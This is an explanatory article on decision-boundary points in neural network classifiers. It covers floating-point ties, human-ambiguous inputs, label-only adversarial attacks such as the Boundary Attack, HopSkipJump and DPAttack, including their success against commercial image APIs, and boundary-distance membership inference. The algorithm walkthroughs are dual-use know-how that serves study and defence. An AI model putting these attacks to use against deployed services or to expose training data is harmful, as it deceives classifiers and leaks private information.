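# Boundary-point attacks on neural network classifiers and how common boundary points are

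## What it means for an input to lie on a decision boundary

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs for which its two highest class scores are equal. A boundary point is an input in this set, either exactly or to within a stated tolerance. Boundary-point attacks use such inputs to make a classifier give a wrong label or to extract information about it. Research on these attacks is part of the wider study of adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make a classifier mislabel them. Researchers have been producing adversarial examples for neural networks since about 2013.

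Boundary points interest attackers because a very small change there can change the label. Sometimes it is enough for the computer to add the same numbers in a different order. An outsider who sees only labels can also learn from a boundary point exactly where one label stops and another begins. How common boundary points are depends heavily on what "on the boundary" means.

### Scores, gaps and distances

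The network computes a number called a logit for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and two classes have equal probabilities exactly when their logits are equal. The score gap is the highest logit minus the second highest. It is zero on the decision boundary and positive everywhere else.

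*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes i and j as {x : fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x)}, where fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i at input x. This definition includes ties that don't affect the label. For example, a photograph of a ship may have equal and very low scores for "frog" and "deer". *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019), which calls boundary points "flip points", also requires that no other class scores higher.

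A classifier with two input numbers shows how gap and distance relate. It computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and outputs A when the score is positive and B when it is negative. The score is the gap between A's logit, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and B's logit, which is always 0. At the point (1, 0.5) the score is 3 + 2 − 5 = 0, so this point lies on the boundary. At (2, 1) the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. A point's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of the weight vector (3, 4), which is √(9 + 16) = 5. The point (2, 1) is therefore at distance 1 from the boundary, and the nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2).

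Multiplying the whole score by 10 gives 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 50, which changes neither the boundary nor any input's label. The gap at (2, 1) grows from 5 to 50, but the weight vector also becomes ten times longer, so the distance to the boundary is still 1. The softmax probability of class A rises too, from 99.3 percent to almost exactly 100 percent, so neither the gap nor the probability alone is enough to tell how far an input is from the boundary.

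The distance also depends on the norm used to measure the change, so a boundary distance means little without its norm. The distance here is 1 in the ℓ2 norm, which measures straight-line distance. It is only 5/7, or about 0.71, in the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each coordinate separately, because changing both coordinates by that amount lowers the score more than changing one.

Dividing the gap by the slope gives the exact distance for a linear score, but only an estimate, often a poor one, for a real network. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared this estimate with the distance to the closest boundary point that a numerical search could find. They used a 12-layer network that told ships from planes in images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images closer than 0.01, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more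 for images farther away. The direction of the slope was more useful than its size. Following it until the scores tied gave, on average, 1.06 times the closest distance found. No such search can guarantee that it has found the closest point, so the distance it gives is an upper bound, as are most of the distances that researchers have measured on natural images.

### Three meanings of "on the boundary"

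In the strictest sense, an input is on the boundary when its two top scores are exactly equal. A looser sense includes inputs whose score gap is smaller than the rounding error in the computation, so the label may depend on how the computer does the arithmetic. The loosest sense, which is the usual one in work on adversarial examples, includes every input whose boundary distance is below the attack radius r, the largest change the attacker is allowed.

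For the linear classifier, the point (1, 0.5) is an exact tie. The point (1.06, 0.58) has a score of 0.5 and lies 0.1 from the line, so an attacker with r = 0.2 can flip its label, but ordinary rounding error would not. At x₁ = 1 − 2⁻⁵³, x₂ = 0.5 + 2⁻⁵³, the true score is 2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶, which is positive, so the correct label is A. However, a computer using standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gets a score of exactly 0.

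The reported share of inputs on the boundary can change from zero to nearly all depending on which of these senses is used.

### Exact ties in real arithmetic

If a classifier's scores vary continuously, as they do in ordinary networks, the gap between the two highest scores must reach zero somewhere on a straight line from an input labelled A to an input labelled B. So any such classifier that assigns more than one label has inputs where the top scores tie exactly. But an input drawn at random will almost never be one of these, much as a dart thrown at a wall has probability zero of landing exactly on a line of no thickness.

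Mityagin (2015), in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function*, gives a short proof that the zeros of an analytic function fill no volume unless the function is zero everywhere. A function is analytic if it equals its own power series near every point. Sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so a network built from analytic activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, has analytic logits. The difference fᵢ − fⱼ is therefore analytic too, and the inputs where the two logits are equal fill no volume unless the logits are equal everywhere.

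The proof starts with the points where the function is zero but its slope is not. These form a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, so they have no volume. At any other zero, the slope is zero too, but some higher derivative is not, because otherwise the function would be zero everywhere. So some derivative is zero there while its own slope is not, which puts the point on a similar surface made up of that derivative's zeros. There are only countably many derivatives, and a countable union of sets without volume also has no volume.

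An exact tie therefore has probability zero if the inputs come from a distribution with a density, because such a distribution gives zero probability to any set without volume. Stored photographs do not have a density, because each pixel takes one of a fixed number of values, usually 256. For them, a similar argument can use the network's parameters instead of its inputs, since for any given image, almost every choice of the final layer's biases gives the classes different scores.

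Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is not analytic. A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided cells and is linear on each. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) proves that almost all ReLU networks with a single output are "generic and transversal", which rules out certain coincidences in how the cells fit together. *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden, 2022) explains that when such a network's output is compared with a threshold, the boundary again has one dimension fewer than the input space, unless the threshold equals the output's value on a cell where the output is constant. A network has finitely many cells, so only finitely many thresholds can be exceptions. A similar exception can occur with several classes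 if every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero across some region. The logits there equal the final layer's constants, so if two classes share the highest constant, the entire region is tied.

### What rounding changes

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only certain scores exactly. The gap between one representable number and the next is called a unit in the last place, or ULP, and it grows with the size of the number. In double precision, the 64-bit format, an ULP is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ just above 1 and 2 at 10¹⁶.

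A computer can get either 0 or 1 for the sum 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶, depending on the order of operations. Working from left to right, it first computes 10¹⁶ + 1, which falls halfway between two representable numbers. The standard rounding rule rounds this down to 10¹⁶, and subtracting 10¹⁶ leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. A classifier that answers A when this sum is above 0.5 and B when it is below would therefore give the same input a different label for each order, although neither computation contains a mistake.

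The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, adds eight numbers between −1 and 1 whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results. All are below 10⁻¹⁶ in size, so they could change a label only very close to the boundary. The errors can be larger in a large network, where a single logit comes from a long series of sums over thousands of terms, often in much coarser number formats.

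BF16 is a 16-bit number format that stores seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 16 and 32, the gap between adjacent BF16 values is 1/8, so logits of 20.01 and 20.05 both round to 20 and become tied. The software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, often choosing whichever class comes first in the list. *FoAViS* (2026), a paper on an image classifier that learns where to look next, describes an extreme case in the scores used to choose where to look. Near 40,000 the gap is 256, so several of the largest scores can round to the same value. Computing those scores in 32 bits avoids the ties.

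Language models give a sense of how often this happens. At every step, a language model classifies its input, and the classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the small model TinyLlama on 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and again in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, always taking the top-scoring token. The outputs differed on 59 problems. In 30 of those 59, the BF16 gap between the top two scores was exactly zero at the step they examined, which in theory has probability zero. Where the outputs agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. The steps from the 59 problems are not representative, since outputs tend to diverge where the gap is small. Across all their tests, the gap fell below 0.001 at roughly 1 percent of steps.

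If rounding moves no logit by more than ε, a gap above 2ε between the top two logits keeps the label fixed, because the top score can fall by at most ε while the runner-up rises by at most ε. But ε depends on the program as much as on the number format. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model, on 500 questions in several software configurations. Processing a question alone instead of in a batch of 50 moved the most affected logit by 0.28 on average and changed the chosen token on 1.0 percent of questions. Switching one internal operation to a mathematically equivalent implementation with more intermediate rounding in BF16 moved that logit by 2.08 on average and changed the token on 8.0 percent of questions. The changes were concentrated on questions where the top two tokens were nearly tied.

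Rounding differences need not be random. Thinking Machines note that a graphics processor repeating the same matrix multiplication normally returns the same bits every time, and that results shift because the software orders its sums differently for different batch sizes. Some operations do vary between runs, because they add numbers in whatever order the processor's parallel parts finish. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) measured how far from the boundary the order of addition can still change the label. They took a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, started with points exactly on its boundary and moved away in steps of 10⁻¹². Labels stopped flipping after 2,400 steps when they tried all the orderings in their test, and after 700 steps in 1,000 ordinary repeated runs. Rounding therefore turns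 the boundary from a surface into a thin band, and ordinary runs may reveal only part of it.

### Inputs that are ambiguous to people

Some boundary points look ambiguous to people, such as a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. Others may look clear to a person, because the model determines where the boundary lies.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested how closely a classifier's uncertainty about an image matches people's. They used an image generator to make handwritten digits that fall between two classes. They steered it either toward images to which a classifier gave two digits about equal probability, or toward images on which two classifiers disagreed, each with more than 90 percent confidence. Images of the second kind lie between the two classifiers' boundaries and need not be near either one. A filter removed images that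 did not look like digits. After excluding careless participants, the researchers had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images. Participants could choose any of the ten digits.

People were confident in about half of the trials, but they split on many other images. When the intended digits were 1 and 7, or 4 and 9, more than 35 percent of the images divided people between the two, compared with fewer than 3 percent for 1 and 8, or 7 and 8. One of the classifiers, a small VGG network, was very poor at predicting which images would divide people. The rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's was 0.08, and rose to 0.74 after further training on the human answers.

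The 0.08 probably overstates the mismatch. The researchers had chosen the images based on how classifiers responded to them, which limits the informative variation in the model's uncertainty, and each image had only about six human answers. Still, a model's boundary clearly differed from the line along which people disagree until training brought the two closer. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the same approach to facial expressions and also finds a link between network boundaries and disagreement among observers. Vlaar (2021), in *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*, showed people and networks generated digits that change gradually from one class to another, and found that networks with the same accuracy on the standard test behaved differently on the in-between images.

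Digits have no true label beyond what people say they are. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoided this problem by using drawings of curves. The task was to decide whether a curve crosses itself, and a formula gave the right answer, so the model's boundary could be compared with the true one. The network, trained on 66 million drawings, was 98.75 percent accurate. Only 6 percent of all drawings lay within a small fixed distance of the true boundary, but 53 percent of those the network got wrong did, so its ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard cases. When an attacker could change the pixels by an amount that is very hard to see, accuracy fell to 12.86 percent, and the drawings misclassified under attack were no closer to the true boundary than drawings in general. When the attacker could only reshape the curve itself, accuracy never fell below 94.8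 percent. The great majority of drawings were therefore close to the model's boundary in some direction in pixel space, although very few were close to the true boundary.

### Three roles in an attack

An attack on a typical input begins with whatever the data supplies and has to cover that input's full boundary distance. Boundary points can come into such an attack as its target. The smallest change that alters a label is the one that just reaches the nearest boundary point, and many attacks try to find it. (Strictly, there is no closest input with a different label, because one can always pick a point slightly nearer to the boundary on the far side. The closest boundary point does exist.)

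An attack may also cross the decision boundary without searching for a point on it. A common method sets a maximum change and searches within that limit for the input that scores highest for the wrong class. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary applied this method to a picture of a ship with a limit of 0.5, and it produced an input 0.494 away that the model classified as a plane. The straight line from the original picture to that input crosses the boundary much earlier, and the closest boundary point they found was only 0.178 away. Since 0.494 is nearly three times that distance, using it to measure the model's robustness on this picture would make the model seem much more robust than it is.

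An attack can also start from a boundary point. The attacker finds or builds an input at which the top class scores almost tie, and a tiny change to the input or to the computation is then enough to change the predicted class. Shanmugavelu and colleagues, for example, started with inputs at the boundary and changed the order of addition by running other work on the same processor. In label-only attacks, the attacker sees only the predicted class, finds a boundary point early, and then moves along the boundary towards the original input.

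### Four counts that go by the name of prevalence

Suppose that inputs' signed distances from the decision boundary of the classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the attack radius is 0.1. The question "How common are boundary points?" then has at least four answers.

| Count | Out of | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural inputs within r of the boundary | Inputs drawn from the data | About 8 percent |
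| Searches that reach the boundary | Searches attempted | 100 percent |
| Conflicting inputs around a boundary point already found | Inputs in a small disc centred on it | 50 percent |
| Real attacks that use boundary points | Known attacks | Unknown |

The 8 percent is the boundary susceptibility probability, the chance that an input drawn from the data lies within the attack radius r of an input with a different predicted label. It depends on the data and on r, and doubling r to 0.2 raises it to about 16 percent. The search always succeeds, however rare boundary points are in the data, because anyone who knows the formula can move straight to the line from any starting point. The 50 percent would be the same even if natural inputs never came near the line, because a straight line through the centre of a disc always cuts it in half.

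Published figures for real networks differ just as widely, and for the same reasons. Even if a search succeeds on every image it tries, that doesn't show how many images were close to the boundary beforehand. Similarly, a dense cluster of conflicting inputs around one boundary point is little evidence of how many such clusters exist. The number of real attacks depends on what attackers want and which easier methods they have, so it can't be derived from the geometry and can only be found from records of actual incidents.

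## How the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump search with labels alone

Many online image classifiers return only a label. An attacker therefore cannot compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises a score fastest, or see whether the score gap is shrinking. Label-only attacks, also called decision-based or hard-label attacks, instead search for places where the label changes. Newer attacks reuse many of the steps in the Boundary Attack (2017) and HopSkipJump (2019) but need far fewer queries (inputs sent to the model).

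### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on deep networks that classify natural photographs. The attack starts with an image that already has a wrong label, even if it looks nothing like the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Most attacks of the time instead started with the original image and changed it until the label became wrong.

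An untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong label, starts from random noise. It draws every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and draws again if the model gives the noise the same label as the original image. A targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label, starts from any image to which the model gives that label.

In each round, the attack then makes up to two moves. It first moves the image a small random step along a sphere centred on the original, which keeps the distance between them constant. If the label is now correct, the attack discards the step. If the label is still wrong, the attack adds a small step straight towards the original, queries the model again, and keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. The distance to the original therefore never grows, and the image never ends a round on the correct side of the boundary.

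The attack adjusts both step lengths according to how often the label stays wrong. Next to a flat boundary, about half of all random sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer than half do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack shortens them. Otherwise it lengthens them. The attack shortens the step towards the original when too few complete moves, made up of a sideways step and a step towards the original, keep the wrong label. Brendel and colleagues suggest a threshold such as 25 percent. The search has converged when the step towards the original has shrunk almost to zero.

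The researchers compared the attack with three attacks that use gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses a single gradient, DeepFool repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps onto it, and the Carlini–Wagner attack runs a long optimisation. The comparison used three networks and 250 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the median squared change per pixel value, in units of 10⁻⁷, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column counts forward passes, which compute a prediction, and backward passes, which compute a gradient.

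| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Passes per image on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10 | 10 | 9.7 | Not reported |
| DeepFool | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 7 forward, 37 backward |
| Carlini–Wagner | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 | 16,000 forward, 16,000 backward |
| Boundary Attack | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 1,200,000 forward |

The Boundary Attack came second to DeepFool on every network. These values are squared changes, so its actual changes were only 12 to 24 percent larger than DeepFool's. They were also very small. A value of 1.0 corresponds to a typical change of 0.0003 per pixel value, less than a tenth of the step between two brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Saving the image in such a file would probably erase most of the change.

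The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per image, although most of the visible progress came early. In one example from Brendel and colleagues, the squared change fell from 0.14 at the start to 0.0021 after 1,229 queries and 0.000044 after 8,272, when the typical change was under two brightness levels. The attack doesn't always find the nearest boundary point. Ten runs on one image ended in two different places, and the squared distance at one was about twice that at the other.

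Defensive distillation, a training method once proposed as a defence, leaves a network with gradients close to zero. FGSM failed completely against distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack still worked because it does not use gradients. Distillation raised the squared change the attack needed only from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 the squared change roughly doubled but remained tiny.

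Brendel and colleagues also tried the attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognised more than 500 brands and another more than 10,000 celebrities. They picked pictures in which the logo or face was clearly visible and which the model identified correctly. Clarifai also returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the labels. For some pictures, such as one with a Shell logo, the squared change was again around 10⁻⁷. For most it was between 0.001 and 0.01, which left slightly noticeable noise in some pictures. The paper gives five examples for each model but no success rate, so it shows that the attack could work on a commercial service but not how often it would.

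### HopSkipJump

In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) attributed part of the number of queries the Boundary Attack needs to its rejected steps, each of which uses a query whose answer is then discarded. HopSkipJump uses such answers to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

HopSkipJump starts, like the Boundary Attack, with an image that has a wrong label. A binary search then finds the boundary on the line between this image and the original. The attack queries the midpoint, keeps the half of the line whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Chen and colleagues stop when the remaining segment is d^(−3/2) of the line's length, where d is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so the search takes 26 queries.

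From the resulting boundary point x, the attack draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and queries the neighbour x + δu_b for each one, where δ is a small distance. It records φ = +1 if the neighbour has a wrong label, which is what the attacker wants, and φ = −1 if the label is correct. The estimated gradient direction is

g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b.

The attack reverses the directions that keep the correct label, then averages them with the directions that lead to a wrong one. Every term in the average therefore points at least slightly away from the correct side of the boundary, and the components along the boundary tend to cancel.

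The classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, which takes two numbers as input, gives a simple example of the estimate. Suppose A is the wrong label and the attack starts at any point on the boundary, querying one neighbour in each of the four axis directions. The neighbours to the right and above are labelled A, and those to the left and below are labelled B. Reversing the left and down directions and then averaging all four gives (½, ½). This is about 8 degrees away from (3, 4), the direction in which A's score grows fastest.

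Real images are much harder because they have so many dimensions. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for the accuracy of such estimates. With q random directions at right angles to one another in d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient averages (1 + 2(q − 1)/π)/d. For 100 directions and 150,528 pixel values, this is about 0.0004, or an angle of almost 89 degrees. The squared cosine is still 64 times the value for a single random direction, and the search makes progress with it. But because the estimates are so inaccurate, label-only attacks on large images need many queries.

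Chen and colleagues prove that, if the scores vary smoothly, the expected direction of the estimate approaches the true gradient direction as δ shrinks to zero. In practice, binary search stops slightly to one side of the boundary, so one label is more common than the other among the neighbours. They therefore subtract the average φ from each φ before multiplying by u_b, and divide by B − 1 instead of B, which makes the estimate less noisy when the labels are unbalanced.

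The attack then steps from the boundary point in the estimated direction, deeper into the region with the wrong label. In round t, the initial step length is the current distance to the original divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the step ends at a point with the wrong label. Another binary search towards the original finds the next boundary point, which is usually closer to the original than the last one. The first round queries 100 neighbours and the number grows in proportion to √t, so 1,000 queries cover roughly five rounds on an ImageNet image.

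The next table gives the median ℓ2 distance between the altered image and the original, for 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, chosen label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

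HopSkipJump got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000, whether or not the attacker chose the label. The reduction in queries was larger on the small CIFAR-10 images when the goal was to change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. HopSkipJump met this limit for around 70 percent of images with 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to match that rate.

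Even 0.84 is probably far above the true boundary distance of these images. The Boundary Attack's result on ResNet-50 after 1.2 million queries corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.12. The two experiments used different images, but Chen and colleagues also report that HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

### Why labels are informative at the boundary

Both attacks keep returning to the boundary because a label reveals little anywhere else. Information theory makes this precise. If a neighbour's label changes with probability p, the answer to one query carries on average

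H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. If half the neighbours change label, H(½) = 1, so every answer carries one full bit. If one in a thousand does, H(0.001) is about 0.011, and the attacker needs almost 90 queries to learn as much. If no neighbour changes label, the answers carry nothing.

The share of neighbours that change label falls very quickly with distance from the boundary, because a random step in a space with many dimensions runs almost parallel to any given surface. Chen and colleagues use this fact to show that, for a point at distance h from a locally flat boundary, the share of neighbours at distance δ from the point that change label is at most (2/c)e^(−c²/2), where c = √(d − 2) · h/δ and d is the number of dimensions. On an ImageNet-sized image, √(d − 2) is 388. If h is 1 percent of δ, then c is 3.88 and fewer than 3 neighbours in 10,000 lie on the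 other side of the boundary.

The same arithmetic shows why random noise is a poor way to attack a typical image. If the boundary were flat, random changes would have to be about 125 times longer than the image's distance to the boundary for one in a thousand to cross it. An attacker who sees only labels could query thousands of slightly altered copies of a photograph and get the same label every time, even though the boundary was close in another direction.

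Binary search is efficient for the same reason, even though its first queries may be far from the boundary. The attacker knows that the label changes somewhere on the line but not in which half, so the label at the midpoint gives about one bit of information. Once the search has found the boundary, querying points near it also gives about one bit per query. The Boundary Attack aims to keep about half of its sideways steps, which also places its queries where answers are most informative, but it uses each answer only to accept or reject a step.

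### What a successful search shows about natural images

These attacks target typical inputs. Chen and colleagues chose test images that the network classified correctly, regardless of how close they were to the boundary. The search then found boundary points, starting from noise or from a picture of something else. In the table above, the distance for HopSkipJump falls from 9.75 to 0.84 as the number of queries increases, with the same photographs and network. Reaching the boundary from every image is therefore not evidence that natural boundary points are common.

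An attack that succeeds within a fixed radius r of the original image proves that an input with a different label lies within r of it. The success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of tested images that have such an input within r, because the search can miss one that exists. A rate measured on randomly chosen images doesn't apply directly to an attacker who can choose an image that is easy to attack.

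The altered images are often boundary points themselves. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) base a defence on this in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*. An adversarial example with a minimal change lies just past the boundary, so the defender attacks it again, and a small further change often restores the original label. They note that restoring the label is harder for examples from black-box attacks, which work without access to the model's internals, because these examples can lie farther past the boundary.

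### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that still uses the kind of estimate central to HopSkipJump, but applies it to the internal code from which an image generator makes a picture. The attack shifts the code in random directions, queries the resulting images and averages the directions, giving each a plus or minus sign according to its image's label.

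Another family of attacks searches for the direction from the original image with the shortest distance to a change of label. Comparing a slightly turned direction with the current best takes only one query. The attacker moves the current best distance along the new direction and checks the label there. If the label is wrong, the boundary is at least as close in that direction. Xu and colleagues add momentum to this search, so that each estimate is made further along the path of earlier steps, and report better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

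RayS, an attack from 2020, simplified the choice of direction by moving every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It flips the signs of these changes in blocks and keeps a flip if the boundary gets closer. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with an attack called DPAttack, which picks its first direction from the spatial frequencies in the image, without any queries, and then flips whole patches that share a sign. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary along this first direction was 0.069 in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with 0.341 for random noise, so much of the saving in queries comes from the choice of first direction.

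Liu and colleagues tested 200 ImageNet images per setting, with an attack radius of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps per pixel value. The version of DPAttack that adjusts its patch size to each image succeeded on 55 percent with 50 queries, 66 percent with 100 and 97.5 percent with 1,000. RayS, an attack from 2020, succeeded on 16.5, 25 and 89.5 percent. The gap was only 8 points at 1,000 queries, so the recent progress is mostly at very small budgets.

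In the same experiment, HopSkipJump succeeds on only 21 percent of images after 5,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which reports a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 at that budget on a ResNet-50, so at least half the images were well within the 0.05 radius. Different images, network weights or attack settings may explain the gap, but comparisons with HopSkipJump in newer papers probably overstate the progress since 2019.

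On four commercial image-labelling services, the same version of DPAttack succeeded for 100 percent of images on Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90 percent on Baidu and 75 percent on Tencent. Successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. With a radius of 0.1, the success rates were between 97 and 100 percent. The Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries are not directly comparable, because they produced a change thousands of times smaller in squared terms. Changing every pixel value by 0.05 gives a squared change of 0.0025, about the size that left slight noise in some of the Clarifai pictures in 2017. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) still describes label-only attacks as often needing up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, which fits a search for the smallest change better than a search for any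 change within a generous limit.

Getting a particular wrong label remains much harder. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that the main obstacle is often finding any direction that leads to the wanted class. On ImageNet, a direction based on a picture from some other class reached the wanted class 0.5 percent of the time, while one based on a picture from the wanted class reached it 10 percent of the time. GuidedRay rotates, crops or recolours a picture from the wanted class to make many altered copies, tests the direction from each copy with a single query, and passes the first that works to the RayS search.

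With 5,000 queries, the attack succeeded in 81 percent of trials on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.03, compared with 52 percent for HopSkipJump. On ImageNet it succeeded in only 40 percent, even at a radius of 0.2, which allows very visible changes of up to 51 brightness steps. Giving the attacker 30 images of the target class instead of one raised the success rate to 77 percent.

Adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples, still blocks most of these attacks on small images. GuidedRay's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 81 to 5.7 percent against a network trained this way. Liu and colleagues, who counted any wrong label as a success, fooled adversarially trained networks on up to 22.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 50.5 percent of ImageNet images with 1,000 queries.

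Not every label-only search aims for a wrong label, and some use boundary points to learn about a model's training data or weights.

### Searching for the boundary in tables

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to tabular data, such as credit card applications, where each input is a row of numbers and categories. The attack makes increasingly large changes to a row until the label changes. It then bisects between the last row with the old label and the first with a new one. Finally, it moves individual entries back towards their original values as long as the label stays wrong. It allows only valid entries throughout, so it can replace a category only with another category.

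Some of the models they attacked are decision trees, whose scores jump between values instead of varying smoothly. The two highest scores of such a model may never be equal, so it may have no boundary points in the strict sense. Bisection still works because it needs only two rows with different labels and can keep narrowing the gap between them.

Across eight models and five datasets, the attack produced the chosen label in 95 to 100 percent of cases within ten iterations. Ten iterations can take more than ten queries, because a single iteration can take several. The attack also needs further evaluations of the model to compute SHAP values, which measure how much each entry contributes to a prediction and which the attack uses to rank the entries. One of the eight models, a language model not trained for the task, labelled only 22 to 53 percent of rows correctly before the attack, so the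 attack's 100 percent success rate against it is weak evidence about robustness. The main results also include no distances, so the edits behind a 100 percent success rate could be tiny or large.

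## Boundary points used to infer training data and recover weights

Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training examples, so an input's distance from the boundary is a clue to whether it was in the training data. The boundary's shape depends on the network's weights, so an attacker with enough boundary points can recover the weights.

### Boundary distance as a sign of membership

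Membership inference is determining whether a particular example was in a model's training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has cancer.

The simplest label-only attack guesses "member" if the model labels the example correctly and "non-member" if it doesn't. When half the tested examples are members, the attack is right with probability

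1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data)/2.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) uses a baseline called the gap attack, which guesses that a point was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. If a model is 100 percent accurate on its training data and 60 percent accurate on new data, the attack guesses correctly 70 percent of the time when half the tested points come from the training data.

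One membership inference attack uses HopSkipJump to estimate each example's ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, and guesses that the example was in the training data if the distance is above a threshold. Misclassified examples are assigned a distance of zero. The attacker chooses the threshold by training a similar model on similar data, so that they know which examples were used in training.

The idea comes from linear classifiers. Earlier attacks used the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on training examples. In a linear classifier, a point's distance from the boundary is proportional to the size of its score, so ranking points by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, but in experiments the two attacks performed about equally well. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for networks trained on either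 30,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, or 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 83.5 | 53.2 |
| Confidence scores | 88.1 | 55.7 |
| Boundary distance | 88.0 | 57.8 |
| Boundary distance and shifted copies of the image | 89.2 | 58.7 |

Most of the success on CIFAR-100 comes from how badly the network overfits, since the gap attack alone reaches 83.5 percent and boundary distance adds 4.5 points. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per example to match the attack that reads confidence scores. Those queries would have cost about 25 cents on a commercial service.

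Boundary distance matters more when a defence hides the confidence scores. MemGuard, for example, distorts the scores without changing the label. On MNIST it reduced the confidence attack's accuracy to 50 percent, no better than guessing, but left the distance attack at 57.8 percent. Only two of the defences that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried consistently reduced the leak. These were strong ℓ2 regularisation, which keeps the weights small, and differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example. Both made the models less accurate.

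Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, also found that training examples lie farther from the boundary than other examples. But the measurement is noisy because the distance HopSkipJump finds depends on its random starting image. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the untargeted version missed the shortest distance for more than half of the examples. Searching towards every class first and then continuing with the closest fixed this for almost all of them.

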